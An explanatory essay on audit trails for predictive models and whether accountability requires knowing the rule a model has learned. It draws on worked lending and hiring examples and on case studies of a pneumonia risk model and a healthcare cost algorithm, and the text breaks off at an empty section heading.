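# Audit trails for predictive models: why understanding what a model has learned matters for accountability and oversight

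## What is an audit trail, and what does a predictive model learn?

A predictive model is a computer program that uses patterns in past cases to turn facts about a new case into a score, a class or a ranking. Banks use such models when deciding on loans, employers when sorting job applications, hospitals when picking patients for extra care, and some courts when deciding on bail. An audit trail is a time-ordered record of what an organisation did with a model, who did it and on whose authority, with safeguards that expose later changes to the record. It lets a regulator, a court or the organisation's own risk department find out what happened.

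A good audit trail can show which version of a model scored an applicant, which data its builders used and which manager approved it. But it may contain nothing about the rule the model used to turn the applicant's details into a score. People disagree about whether accountability requires knowing that rule, and the disagreement is hard to follow without some idea of where the rule comes from.

### How a model acquires its rule

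Plenty of decision software learns nothing. Officials agree on an income ceiling for a benefit, programmers write it into code, and the computer applies it. Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, in the textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, contrast this with what they call predictive optimization: decision makers pick an outcome they want to predict, and a computer works out from data which facts predict it and how much each should count. (Between the two lies software that imitates past human judgments, such as teachers' essay grades.)

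A toy example shows the mechanics. A lender has records of six past borrowers, where a real one would have many thousands. It knows one fact about each, whether the person had a gap in employment, and it knows how the loan ended. Three borrowers had a gap, and two of them defaulted. Three had none, and one of them defaulted. The lender's analysts choose a standard type of model, logistic regression, which computes the probability of default *p* as

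*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b* + *w*·*x*))

Here *x* is 1 for a borrower with a gap and 0 for a borrower without one, and training finds the values of *b* and *w* that best fit the six outcomes. The best fit is the one with the smallest total loss. Each borrower who defaulted adds −log *p* to the loss, and each who repaid adds −log(1 − *p*), so confident wrong predictions add a lot to the loss. The training program can start with *b* and *w* at zero, which gives every borrower a default probability of one half. Raising *w* slightly then lowers the loss, because most borrowers with a gap defaulted. The program raises *w*, recalculates the loss, and keeps adjusting both numbers until no small change lowers it further. It ends at about *b* = −0.69 and *w* = 1.39. The model now gives a default probability of one third without a gap and two thirds with one, which means a gap multiplies the odds of default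 by four.

The analysts chose the type of model, the input and the outcome, but the factor of four came from the six cases, and six other cases would have produced a different number. In this sense, a model "learns" a rule that no one wrote. Barocas and colleagues point out how much this changes where people exercise judgment. People who draw up a policy by hand argue about the criteria and their weights, whereas people who build a predictive model argue mostly about what to predict and set the weights by what makes the predictions accurate.

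If a model has only one input, anyone can read the rule it learned. A credit model may take hundreds of inputs and combine hundreds of decision trees, each a branching series of yes-or-no questions selected by the training program. The effect of an employment gap may then depend on the applicant's savings, the length of the loan and a dozen other things. Even with every number in the model available to them, its builders may be unable to say how a gap affects a score. *How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes this kind of opacity from two more familiar ones: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, and the public's lack of technical training. A court order can end secrecy and a hired expert can make up for a lack of training, but neither helps much when the difficulty lies in the size and form of the rule itself.

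Rules written by people are not always clearer than learned ones. Barocas and colleagues cite work by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang on American housing authorities, which gave veterans priority over households with especially heavy rents, although helping those households seems closer to the policy's basic aim. The authorities seldom stated the reason explicitly in their deliberations. Using a predictive model would at least have forced them to name a target. But even when a model's target is clearly stated, nobody may have examined the rule it learned, whereas people can still read a written rule after its reasons are lost.

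*Technologies for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Toreini, Aitken and colleagues, 2020) divides work on a model into training, testing and inference, which is the model's use on new cases. In testing, builders typically measure the share of cases that the model classifies correctly. A high share is good evidence that the model's rule works on similar cases, but weak evidence of what the rule is. Barocas and colleagues describe an essay-grading model that gives higher marks for sophisticated vocabulary. Because good writers tend to use such words, the model may agree with human graders quite well without checking whether an essay is logical or true.

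### Proxies

Vocabulary in that example is a proxy, meaning that it stands in for something else. Inputs can be proxies for facts that the builders deliberately left out. Suppose that women in the lender's records have employment gaps more often than men, because more of them stopped work to raise children. Although the model has no column for sex, it will assign a higher risk to women more often than to men. The loss formula does not measure this difference, because it contains only predictions and outcomes. Removing employment gaps from the inputs is not an obvious remedy, because a gap may carry real information about income as well as sex, and a model with many inputs can often recover much the same information from the others.

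The outcome a model predicts is also usually a proxy to some degree, because builders tend to settle for an outcome they have data on. Barocas and colleagues give as examples college grades as a proxy for scholastic achievement, arrests for crime, and the cost of care for the need for care. Police miss many crimes and may be selective about whom they arrest, so a model that predicts arrests very accurately will reproduce habits of policing as well as patterns of crime. A proxy outcome at least leaves a trace in the paperwork because somebody had to choose it, but an input that works as a proxy may leave none.

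### Accountability, transparency and trust

Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a superior. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. His *Two Concepts of Accountability* (2010) calls this accountability as a mechanism and separates it from accountability as a virtue, which is how people use the word when they praise an institution as well run. The mechanism is the more useful idea here because one can check whether it exists.

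The definition excludes a company that only publishes an account of its principles, because the company is not explaining itself to anyone in particular and need not answer questions. A body that can only listen is not a forum in the full sense, because for Bovens the possibility of consequences separates being held to account from supplying information. He deliberately avoids the word "sanction" because ombudsmen in many countries cannot impose formal penalties but still get people redress.

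The actor in this scheme is a person or an organisation, so accountability for a model always falls on someone who built it, sold it or used it. The organisation that builds or sells a system is its provider, and the one that makes decisions with it is its deployer. They may well be different companies, each with only part of the relevant knowledge. Bovens's two-sided scheme also gives the person who was refused the loan no formal place, unless that person can act as a forum. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) therefore adds the public as a third party beside developers and regulators, with courts often arbitrating disputes over harm.

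Bovens regards transparency as an important precondition of accountability but not a form of it, because open information need not involve scrutiny by any specific forum. A lender could publish its entire model online without having to answer to anyone about it. According to *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), supporters of the relational view likewise treat explainability as necessary but not sufficient. The contested part is whether it is necessary, which depends largely on what exactly a forum needs explained.

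Unlike both, trust is an attitude, and people can hold it for bad reasons. Toreini and colleagues reserve "trustworthy" for systems whose properties justify trust, and they list explainability and auditability as two separate properties of this kind. A system is explainable if its outcomes can be explained to the people who deal with it, and auditable if outsiders can supervise, challenge or monitor its operation. A system can have good records for auditors without an intelligible account of its outputs.

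### What an audit trail contains

Accountability in Bovens's sense depends on records, because the actor answers after the fact, often months later, when staff have left and the software has changed. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives the fullest recent design for such records. The design is for language models, the systems behind chatbots, but most of the events it logs (a dataset registered, a training run, an evaluation, a deployment) also occur in the life of a credit-scoring model.

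Their design has three layers. In the capture layer, small pieces of code attached to ordinary development tools write an entry whenever something notable happens, such as when training starts or the live system's settings change. The store layer keeps the entries in a file that only accepts additions. In the use layer, an auditor filters the entries by model, dataset or deployment, rebuilds the sequence of events and checks that the file is intact. Every entry has a time, an actor, an event type, identifiers and a field for details.

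The design differs from ordinary technical logging by recording human decisions alongside technical events. An *Approval* entry records, for example, that someone authorised a model for release. A *RiskWaiver* records permission to depart from a standard control, within a stated time or scope. An *Attestation* records a formal statement, for example that the evaluation was complete. Each entry includes the person or role responsible, the reason or statement, the scope and the supporting documents. Many organisations leave these records in email threads, where investigators struggle to match them with the technical history. When both are in the same file, an auditor can check mechanically whether any deployment went ahead without prior approval.

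A record is poor evidence if its keeper can change it unnoticed, and the usual protection is a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, any change gives a different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint. Ojewale and colleagues use a standard hash function, SHA-256, to compute each entry's fingerprint from its content and the previous entry's fingerprint. The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses the fixed word "GENESIS" instead. Below is a chain for the lender, with invented fingerprints cut to four characters.

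| Entry | Content | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dataset registered: loans 2019–2024 | GENESIS | 7c1e |
| 2 | Evaluation: model 1 wrong in 19% of test cases | 7c1e | b94a |
| 3 | Approval: head of credit risk releases model 1 | b94a | 05d2 |

Suppose someone changes 19% to 14% in entry 2 after a complaint. An auditor recalculates the entry's fingerprint and gets, say, 3f60, but the file has b94a, so the check fails at entry 2. A more careful forger also replaces b94a with 3f60 in the last column of that row. The check then fails at entry 3, which still lists b94a as the previous entry's fingerprint. To fix this, the forger must change the content of entry 3, which changes that entry's own fingerprint from 05d2. In a longer file, the same problem recurs at every later entry.

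Nakrani (2026) tested *AuditWeave*, a small software library built on the same principle, by making 2,000 random alterations to test files: edits, deletions, insertions and changes of order. The check caught all of them, as the mathematics implies it must. It took about 1.2 seconds for a file of 100,000 entries, so computing time is no obstacle to keeping such a record.

The protection still has a gap. A forger who controls the whole file can recompute every fingerprint and produce a valid chain. Cutting entries off the end is even easier. If the forger removes entry 3, the approval, from the lender's file, the first two entries still form a valid chain. A chain alone therefore cannot show that nobody has truncated the trail, although Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying it does. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for genetic designs, specifies that the checker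 needs the latest fingerprint and the number of entries from an independent source. If the lender's regulator holds "3 entries, 05d2", the checker can detect both forgeries. Ojewale and colleagues do offer external timestamping as an option. Someone must also audit the log because, as Crosby and Wallach (2009) argue in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, a log that nobody audits is not tamper-evident, however it is built.

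An intact chain also doesn't prove that the record is complete, because an event that nobody recorded leaves no gap in the fingerprints. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, treat completeness as a separate condition, which an auditor has to test against a record that somebody else keeps. For emails sent by an AI agent, they use the mail gateway's log. For the lender, an auditor might compare the scored applications with those that arrived through the website.

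Even a complete and intact trail offers, as Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge, "chronological and structural traceability but not causal explanation". In one of their scenarios, a bank's assistant recommends a mortgage that turns out to be unsuitable for the customer. Investigators can use the trail to establish which version was running, with which settings and under whose approval. To find out why this customer received that advice, they still have to analyse other logs and interview staff. The same limit applies to a scoring model. Its trail may include a fingerprint of the model file, a 64-character string that can prove beyond reasonable doubt which learned rule was in force on a given day. But nobody can tell from that string how an employment gap affects a score.

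### Four kinds of record

*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) divides record-keeping for such systems into two broad forms. Records *about* a system cover how people commissioned, built and monitored it, while records *from* a system cover how it ran. For predictive models, a finer division helps, because results across many cases and the rule behind those results are easy to confuse with either kind of record.

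| Kind of record | An entry at the lender | Question it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Process | The head of credit risk approved model 1 after an evaluation | Did the organisation follow its own procedure? |
| Single decisions | Application 4,117: inputs, model 1, risk 0.67, refused by a loan officer | What happened to this applicant? |
| Outcomes | Refusal and default rates for men and for women | Do results differ between groups? |
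| Learned rule | A gap in employment multiplies the odds of default by four | On what basis does the model score people? |

These kinds of record overlap in practice, but none replaces the others. Two lenders could refuse the same share of women and make the same number of errors even if one's model relies on debt and income and the other's on employment gaps. Their outcome records would match, and their process records might too. Their decision logs would differ, and with enough logged cases a statistician could use the inputs and scores to approximate the two rules, though only to the extent that the logged applicants vary. Most laws on logging concern process and single decisions, as does "reviewability", a proposal to base accountability on records of the whole decision process.

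Software can record process events and decisions as they occur, and a spreadsheet can turn the results into rates, but someone usually has to investigate the model to state the rule it learned. The six-borrower model is an easy exception because its two numbers are the rule. For a model with hundreds of interacting inputs, the investigator must first decide what counts as an adequate statement of the rule: the average effect of each input, its effect for one applicant, or the conditions under which the score changes sharply. These statements can differ for the same model, and a forum that asks why one person was refused may need a different one from a forum that asks whether the lender should use the model at all.

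## Why might accountability require knowing what a model has learned?

Many writers think that an organisation cannot fully account for what it does unless someone has examined the rule its model learned, however good the organisation's other records are.

1. To answer for a decision, an organisation has to give its reasons.
2. If a model shaped the decision, those reasons include the rule the model learned, and no person wrote that rule or can recite it.
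3. So someone has to find out what the rule is before anyone can justify it, contest it, correct it or trace a fault in it to a responsible party.

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) takes the typical view that after a system causes harm, people must be able to trace its reasoning to diagnose the failure and assign responsibility. This is often right for certain purposes, but it is too strong as a claim about all accountability, because some forms of accountability don't require knowing the system's reasons.

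### When an organisation owes reasons

If accountability means an obligation to explain and justify one's conduct, as it does for Bovens, then by definition it seems to require giving reasons. Yet the law has long allowed some decisions to be made without them. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) collects several American examples. Under strict liability, a manufacturer pays for injuries from a badly designed product regardless of how it arrived at the design. Juries don't have to explain why they believed a witness, partly because jurors who had to defend their verdicts in public might prefer popular verdicts to correct ones. A judge does have to explain a criminal sentence, so that the defendant can detect and challenge an error.

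They draw three conditions from these cases for when people usually think a decision maker owes an explanation. The decision must affect someone else, someone must be able to act on an error if it is found, and there must be some reason to suspect one, such as a doubtful input, a baffling result or a decision maker with a motive to cheat. A refused job application usually meets the first two conditions. The third is harder to meet, because an applicant who doesn't know that a model uses career gaps has no reason to suspect that it misuses them.

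By their standard, an explanation should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors in the decision were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases came out differently. None of these answers requires a full description of the computation.

Kim and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Accountability*, define accountability more narrowly, as being able to find out whether a system behaves as promised. If a provider promises that its model will be wrong in at most 15% of cases, a test can check this without anyone knowing the reasons for the model's decisions. But people also object to the reasons for a decision, regardless of the overall results. Behrends, Basl and Grant argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that decision makers have duties of consideration towards the people they judge, and that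 using automated systems sometimes violates these duties. On that view, an employer that rejects an applicant for an irrelevant reason wrongs that person, even if its hiring record is excellent.

### A rule that nobody wrote

When no person wrote a system's decision rule, publishing the source code does little to make up for that. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) point out in *Accountable Algorithms* that a machine learning system's code shows how the system learns, but not the decision rule it learned from the data. A reader of the six-borrower lender's code would find the formula and the training procedure, but not the factor of four.

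Somebody can still be held responsible for a learned rule. As Kroll and colleagues note, choosing to deploy a system that people cannot interpret, instead of one they can, is itself a design decision. Somebody can be asked to defend that decision. Organisations also routinely defend rules written by others. An employer that buys a typing test can explain why it uses the test without finding whoever devised it, because it can read the test and see what it measures. With a learned rule, the employer doesn't know what criterion it has adopted until someone investigates.

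The investigation may also come too late. A doctor who gave no reasons for a diagnosis can usually supply them afterwards if a patient sues. Doshi-Velez and colleagues contrast this with software, which keeps nothing for later explanation unless its designers arrange for it to. They recommend storing the data from each decision so that someone can reconstruct and probe the decision later. Even that may not be enough if a dispute depends on a fact nobody collected. For example, an investigator cannot identify proxies for age in a dataset if nobody measured age.

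### Two equally accurate hiring rules

Suppose an employer wants a model that selects applicants for interview. It has records of 1,000 past applicants and hired all of them, so it knows which ones performed well. Rule A is to invite everyone who scored 70 or more on a test, and Rule B is to invite everyone without a career gap.

| Test score | Career gap | Applicants | Good performers | Rule A | Rule B |
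|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 or more | No | 400 | 380 | Invite | Invite |
| 70 or more | Yes | 100 | 50 | Invite | Reject |
| Below 70 | No | 100 | 50 | Reject | Invite |
| Below 70 | Yes | 400 | 20 | Reject | Reject |

Under Rule A, the employer invites 500 people, of whom 380 + 50 = 430 are good performers. It rejects the other 500, of whom 50 + 380 = 430 are poor performers. The rule is right for 860 people out of 1,000. Rule B produces the same totals, and each rule invites 70 poor performers and rejects 70 good ones.

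Yet the rules give different predictions for 200 people, the 100 with a high score and a gap and the 100 with a low score and no gap. Half of each group performed well, so each rule is right about 100 of the 200, and the test gives no reason to prefer either. More training on the same two facts would not break the tie, because a rule is most accurate when it predicts the majority outcome in each row of the table, and the two middle rows have no majority. Researchers call it model multiplicity when different rules perform equally well.

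Suppose the employer's model has learned Rule B, and it rejects someone who scored 82 and has a two-year gap. The decision log accurately records a score of 82, a career gap, model version 3, the output "reject", and a recruiter's confirmation. An investigator can use this entry to rule out Rule A, which would have led to an invitation. But the entry fits both Rule B and a rule that requires a high score and no gap, which is also right for 860 people. It also fits a rule that requires people with gaps to score at least 85. The employer would have to defend the rejection differently under Rule B than under this last rule, because no score would have been high enough under Rule B, whereas the applicant missed the 85 threshold by only three points.

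The process record can't be used to tell which rule the model learned, because it shows approval of a model that was right in 86% of test cases, and both rules achieve that accuracy. A few hundred log entries would reveal Rule B, but only because this model has two inputs.

If the model still runs, Doshi-Velez and colleagues suggest a faster method, which is to feed it variations of the original case that differ in one respect. The investigator removes the gap and leaves the score at 82, and the output becomes "invite". Then she restores the gap and raises the score to 100, and the output stays at "reject". These two trials show that the gap decided this case and that a better score would not have helped. The investigator can learn this without examining the model's internals or revealing a trade secret. But the two trials do not show how the model treats people without gaps, for whom the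 score might matter a great deal. Finding that out takes many more trials, and some are hard to construct. To test whether a system that works from photographs discriminates by gender, for example, an investigator needs a second face that is similar in every way except gender.

### Justifying, contesting, correcting and tracing

Being able to read Rule B does not justify it. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, distinguish two complaints that people often confuse. A model is inscrutable if it is too complex to follow, and nonintuitive if people can follow its rules but cannot make sense of them. They use an example from the legal scholar Pauline Kim, who cites a finding that employees who installed a web browser other than the one supplied with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. The rule is easy to follow, but nobody really knows why it works.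 Initiative might explain it, but such explanations are easy to invent and may be false.

Selbst and Barocas conclude that explaining a model is necessary but not sufficient for judging it, because people also have to ask why its rules are what they are. They look for the answer in records of how the model was developed. In their hypothetical case, a lender's model uses social media data that predict default for no evident reason, and Black applicants sue because it turns them down more often. An engineer asked how these data relate to creditworthiness can only point to the correlation. But the team's documents might show that it tried the model with and without these data and found a smaller racial disparity when it included them. That would be a real argument for the rule, and nobody could find it by studying the model alone. Such records can justify a strange rule, but people have to know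 that the model uses the rule before they can ask why.

People may also fail to contest a decision because they don't recognise that the reason they were given is a bad one. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified, but every employer rejected him. All the applications involved personality tests, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder about eighteen months earlier. His father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and complained to the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Most applicants with the same score would not have known it was worth a complaint. Similarly, someone who learns that they were rejected for a job because of a poor credit score is unlikely to know that the employer treated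 the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful one.

Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on "informed self-advocacy", which is people's ability to represent their interests to decision makers, plan around the rules and get mistakes corrected. To hold a decision maker to account, people need to know the relevant rule and the main reasons for thinking it appropriate. To plan, they need to know the rule and have causal knowledge, such as what people generally have to do to become reliable borrowers. Neither usually requires a detailed explanation of their own case. The Australian government's software for detecting welfare overpayments spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year, which led to false debt notices for people with seasonal or irregular work. Once campaigners had publicised the method, recipients could identify the mistake in their own notices.

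That example is a somewhat favorable case for the general rule. The income calculation was a short formula that anyone could check against their own payslips, but a learned rule with hundreds of interacting inputs may have no summary that is short and accurate enough to check this way. Vredenburgh accepts that some processes can only be described abstractly and somewhat inaccurately, and makes the response depend on the stakes. If a decision distributes serious harms or things people are entitled to, the right rules out opaque procedures that leave people no chance to understand how to comply. If it distributes benefits, as hiring does, a more abstract explanation may be enough. Experts should help people use what they are told, free of charge, as caseworkers help welfare claimants.

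Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, deny that people have such a right in most cases. If they are right, this would weaken a rejected applicant's claim to an explanation more than a regulator's, because a regulator may need to know the rule whether or not any individual has a right to hear it. For public bodies, there is also a democratic argument. Seth Lazar, in a paper summarised in MINT Research's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation*, holds that people at large must be able to know how those with governing power use it, and to challenge them.

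Knowing what a model has learned helps people correct its errors and trace who is responsible for them. An employer that knows only that its model rejected a capable person can't tell whether to collect more data, lower the threshold or repair the test. If it knows that employment gaps decided the outcome, it can examine how the model uses them. Suppose a software company trained the model on records the employer supplied. If the gaps caused the error, investigators need to find out who chose to include them, and the process record may well name that person. If the cause was a badly marked test, someone else is probably responsible. The audit trail can identify who took each step, but investigators still have to know which step caused the error.

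### Human decisions are opaque too

Employers hire people on recruiters' advice without knowing exactly how the recruiters reached it. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, think that critics hold software to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. When people judge whether someone will reoffend or repay a loan, they often rely on impressions they aren't conscious of. They are also frequently wrong about their own motives and make up reasons afterwards. Even a judge may settle on a fair outcome first and then search for a precedent to support it. If regulators insist on full inspection of software, they may keep out tools that decide better than people do.

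Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* reduces the argument to two premises: opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision makers, and if so, the concern that it should be more transparent is mistaken. The second premise is the weak one, because the difficulty of questioning recruiters is no reason to stop examining software, especially when software is in some ways easier to examine. An investigator can test a model thousands of times by giving it the same applicant with and without a career gap, but can't expect a recruiter's second look at an applicant to be unaffected by the first. Doshi-Velez and colleagues add that the reason for sparing juries from explaining themselves does not apply to models, which feel no social pressure. A model can also affect more people, since one recruiter's dislike of career gaps affects only that recruiter's applicants, while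 a popular screening product can apply the same rule at every employer in town.

The objection does limit how far investigators need to look inside a model. Zerilli and colleagues mainly object to the demand to inspect a system's internal workings, not to a right to explanation. In their view, explanations of software should stay at the level of ordinary reasons, just as nobody asks a judge for a description of brain activity. In a later paper, Zerilli argues that an explanation that tracks a system's behaviour will often be enough, although deeper ones are sometimes required. "This model rejects anyone with a career gap" is an explanation that tracks behaviour, so investigators still need to know what rule the model has learned.

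Psychology may explain some of the double standard. Young (2022) reports for the British Psychological Society that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think people worry more about opaque algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand human decisions. If so, that is at least as good a reason to examine recruiters more closely as to examine software less.

### Is accuracy enough?

The philosopher Alex John London made a more serious objection in a 2019 article on medical AI. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and they still don't fully understand why lithium stabilises mood. Evidence that the drugs worked justified their use, whereas plausible theories about mechanisms have often misled doctors. London therefore considers it more important to validate a system's accuracy carefully, for a defined task, than to explain how the system works.

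Statistical evidence is enough to hold some systems accountable. Doshi-Velez and colleagues argue that it is enough where people can define the desired outcome completely and can accept waiting for some failures to occur. Their example is an automatic landing system that has fewer safety incidents than human pilots. They also admit that demanding explanations could lead designers to discard a more accurate system, or staff to pick a worse decision because it is easier to defend. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, want lawmakers to face that trade-off openly by considering interpretable models, even where these are less accurate, instead of relying on explanations added afterwards.

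The hiring example shows a limit to the objection. An accuracy of 86% is a good reason to prefer either rule to tossing a coin, which would be right for about 500 people, but it is no reason to prefer Rule B to Rule A. The choice between the two rules is what matters for the 100 high scorers with gaps. The comparison with aspirin is also inexact. A doctor who doesn't know how aspirin works still knows what the prescription was, whereas an employer with an unexamined model is more like a doctor who hands out unlabelled pills from a bottle with a good record. A patient also normally shares the doctor's aim, while a rejected applicant loses out under a policy that serves the employer.

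Accuracy can also change in ways that someone who knows the rule could foresee. Suppose a new parental leave scheme changes who has career gaps, and 80 of the next 100 high scorers with gaps would perform well, up from 50. The other three groups stay the same. Rule A is now right for 380 + 80 + 50 + 380 = 890 people, and Rule B for 380 + 20 + 50 + 380 = 830. The two rules were equally accurate in the original test, so the employer would discover the problem only by following up new cases, which is difficult because it no longer hires the people Rule B rejects. A manager who knew that the model relied on gaps could have warned of the problem when the scheme was announced.

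### Which purposes need which knowledge?

Much of the disagreement arises because people treat accountability as having a single purpose when it has several. The table sorts the main ones by what each requires, using the hiring model as the example.

| Purpose | Knowledge required | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a criterion is acceptable | General rule, and the reasons for adopting it | Should career gaps count at all? |
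| Foreseeing failures | General rule | What happens if more parents take leave? |
| Planning an application | General rule, and what improves performance | Is it worth retaking the test? |
| Challenging one refusal | Reason in that case | Did the gap decide it? |
| Correcting a factual error | Reason in that case | Did a gap recorded by mistake matter? |
| Checking consistency | Neither | Did everyone face the same model? |
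| Measuring overall performance | Neither | Is the model right for 860 in 1,000? |
| Compensating under strict liability | Neither | Did the system cause a loss? |

Explaining one decision is sometimes a poor substitute for explaining the model's general rule. "You would have had an interview without the gap in your work history" is true, but the applicant can't undo the gap. Selbst and Barocas complain that such explanations take the rule as given and shift responsibility for bad outcomes from the designers to the people affected. An applicant who wants to argue that gaps should never count needs to know how the model treats everyone.

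Consistency is the clearest case in which neither is necessary. Kroll and colleagues describe cryptographic techniques by which an organisation can prove that it applied one announced set of rules in every case, without revealing sensitive details. They add that such a proof does not make the rules good policy. Rule B, applied consistently, would still turn away every high scorer with a gap. Some uses of a model are also objectionable whatever its rule. Selbst and Barocas imagine a lender that uses ordinary default predictions to find people in underserved communities who will accept inflated interest rates. One can condemn that without knowing how the model makes its predictions.

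A regulator can also learn one fact about a model without learning its full rule. A 2016 blog post by Kroll's group, also titled *accountable algorithms*, proposes that policymakers think in terms of invariants, which are facts about a system that hold for every input. "Changing the career gap never changes the result" is an invariant of Rule A but is false of Rule B, so a regulator concerned only about gaps would need to know only whether that statement holds. But the regulator must already suspect gaps to ask for that guarantee, and the most harmful proxies may be ones that nobody has thought of.

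## What has inspection of such models revealed?

Researchers and journalists have examined several models used to judge people and found faults that the builders had not intended. Some investigators read the model's rule directly, some fed the model altered inputs, and others compared its scores with facts that the builders had not used. The last method, called an outcome test, can be done without knowing the rule, so these examples also give some idea of how often inspection was necessary.

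### Asthma as a sign of low risk

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large American project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. The most accurate models were neural networks, which pass the inputs through layers of weighted sums and are very hard to read. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

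The project also tried a method that learned readable if-then rules. It was less accurate, but the researchers could see that one of its rules assigned a lower risk of death to pneumonia patients with a history of asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the care that had lowered their risk.

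The researchers assumed the neural networks had learned the asthma rule because the simpler method had, though nobody found it inside the networks. They knew how to fix this problem, for instance by removing asthma from the inputs, but they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also get unusually aggressive treatment, and a network might then rate them as safe to send home. The project therefore used logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma effect but held it in a single weight that the researchers could change by hand.

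Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues reanalyzed the records of 14,199 of these patients with an additive model. Such a model adds up a separate score for each input and for a few pairs of inputs, so people can view each score as a graph. The team's model reached an AUC of 0.858, slightly better than logistic regression at 0.843. The graph for asthma again showed a lower risk. So did the graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns the original researchers had not noticed. The team suspected that patients with those two conditions also got earlier or more aggressive care, but had not yet confirmed it. The graph for heart rate exposed an oddity in the data, where no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, and 91% had a recorded rate of 0, apparently because staff entered 0 for anything normal.

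Checking the model's predictions against patient outcomes would have missed the asthma problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of asthma patients die when they get intensive care and 20% would die without it. A model that predicts a 5% risk for them matches the recorded outcomes. It will also do well on patients held back for testing, and on a separate test of asthma patients alone, because those patients had intensive care too. In the slides for *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana points out that such predictions improve a model's score on the test set. He adds that the model would be good for a health insurer, who presumably wants to know what will happen under usual care, but that it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

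Thinking harder about the target might have raised a general concern, since the deaths in these records occurred despite whatever care the hospital gave. But that concern applies to every patient and does not single out asthma. Doctors could have listed the conditions that bring extra care, yet the original project missed the patterns for chest pain and lung disease even after the asthma rule had shown what to look for. A clinical trial might have revealed the problem, but it would have done so by harming patients. Of the cases here, this one is the strongest argument for reading the rules a model has learned.

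### Cost in place of illness

American health systems use commercial models to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used model at a large academic hospital, with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The model used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% of scores for the programme and asked doctors to consider others above the 55th percentile.

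The model predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But medical records showed that Black patients at the threshold for automatic enrolment had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of conditions, probably because they faced barriers to getting care and received worse treatment when they got it, so an accurate prediction of cost understated how ill they were. The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

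They then trained three new models on the hospital's data in the same way, changing only the outcome each one predicted. The table shows who was in the top 3% of each model's scores, and those patients' share of the hospital's total cost and chronic illness.

| Outcome predicted | Black patients in top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
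| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

All three models did reasonably well at finding expensive and ill patients, so a buyer who looked at overall performance could have defended any of them. But the choice of which outcome to predict almost doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-scoring group.

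The researchers found the fault with an outcome test and explained it by looking at what the model was built to predict. They didn't need to know how it weighed a diagnosis or a prescription. Reading the learned rule probably would have helped little, because each line of a rule that predicts future costs from past costs and diagnoses looks sensible. The target was already known. The Society of Actuaries had compared ten leading models of this kind, including this one, and measured their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. A test against illness was missing, and running one required someone to doubt that cost was a good stand-in for illness.

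The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and found the same bias. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a new target that combined health with cost, keeping the inputs and training process the same, and the excess fell by 84% to 7,758. Human review had done much less to reduce the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those the hospital enrolled, and the researchers estimated that choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%.

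### Two models for welfare fraud

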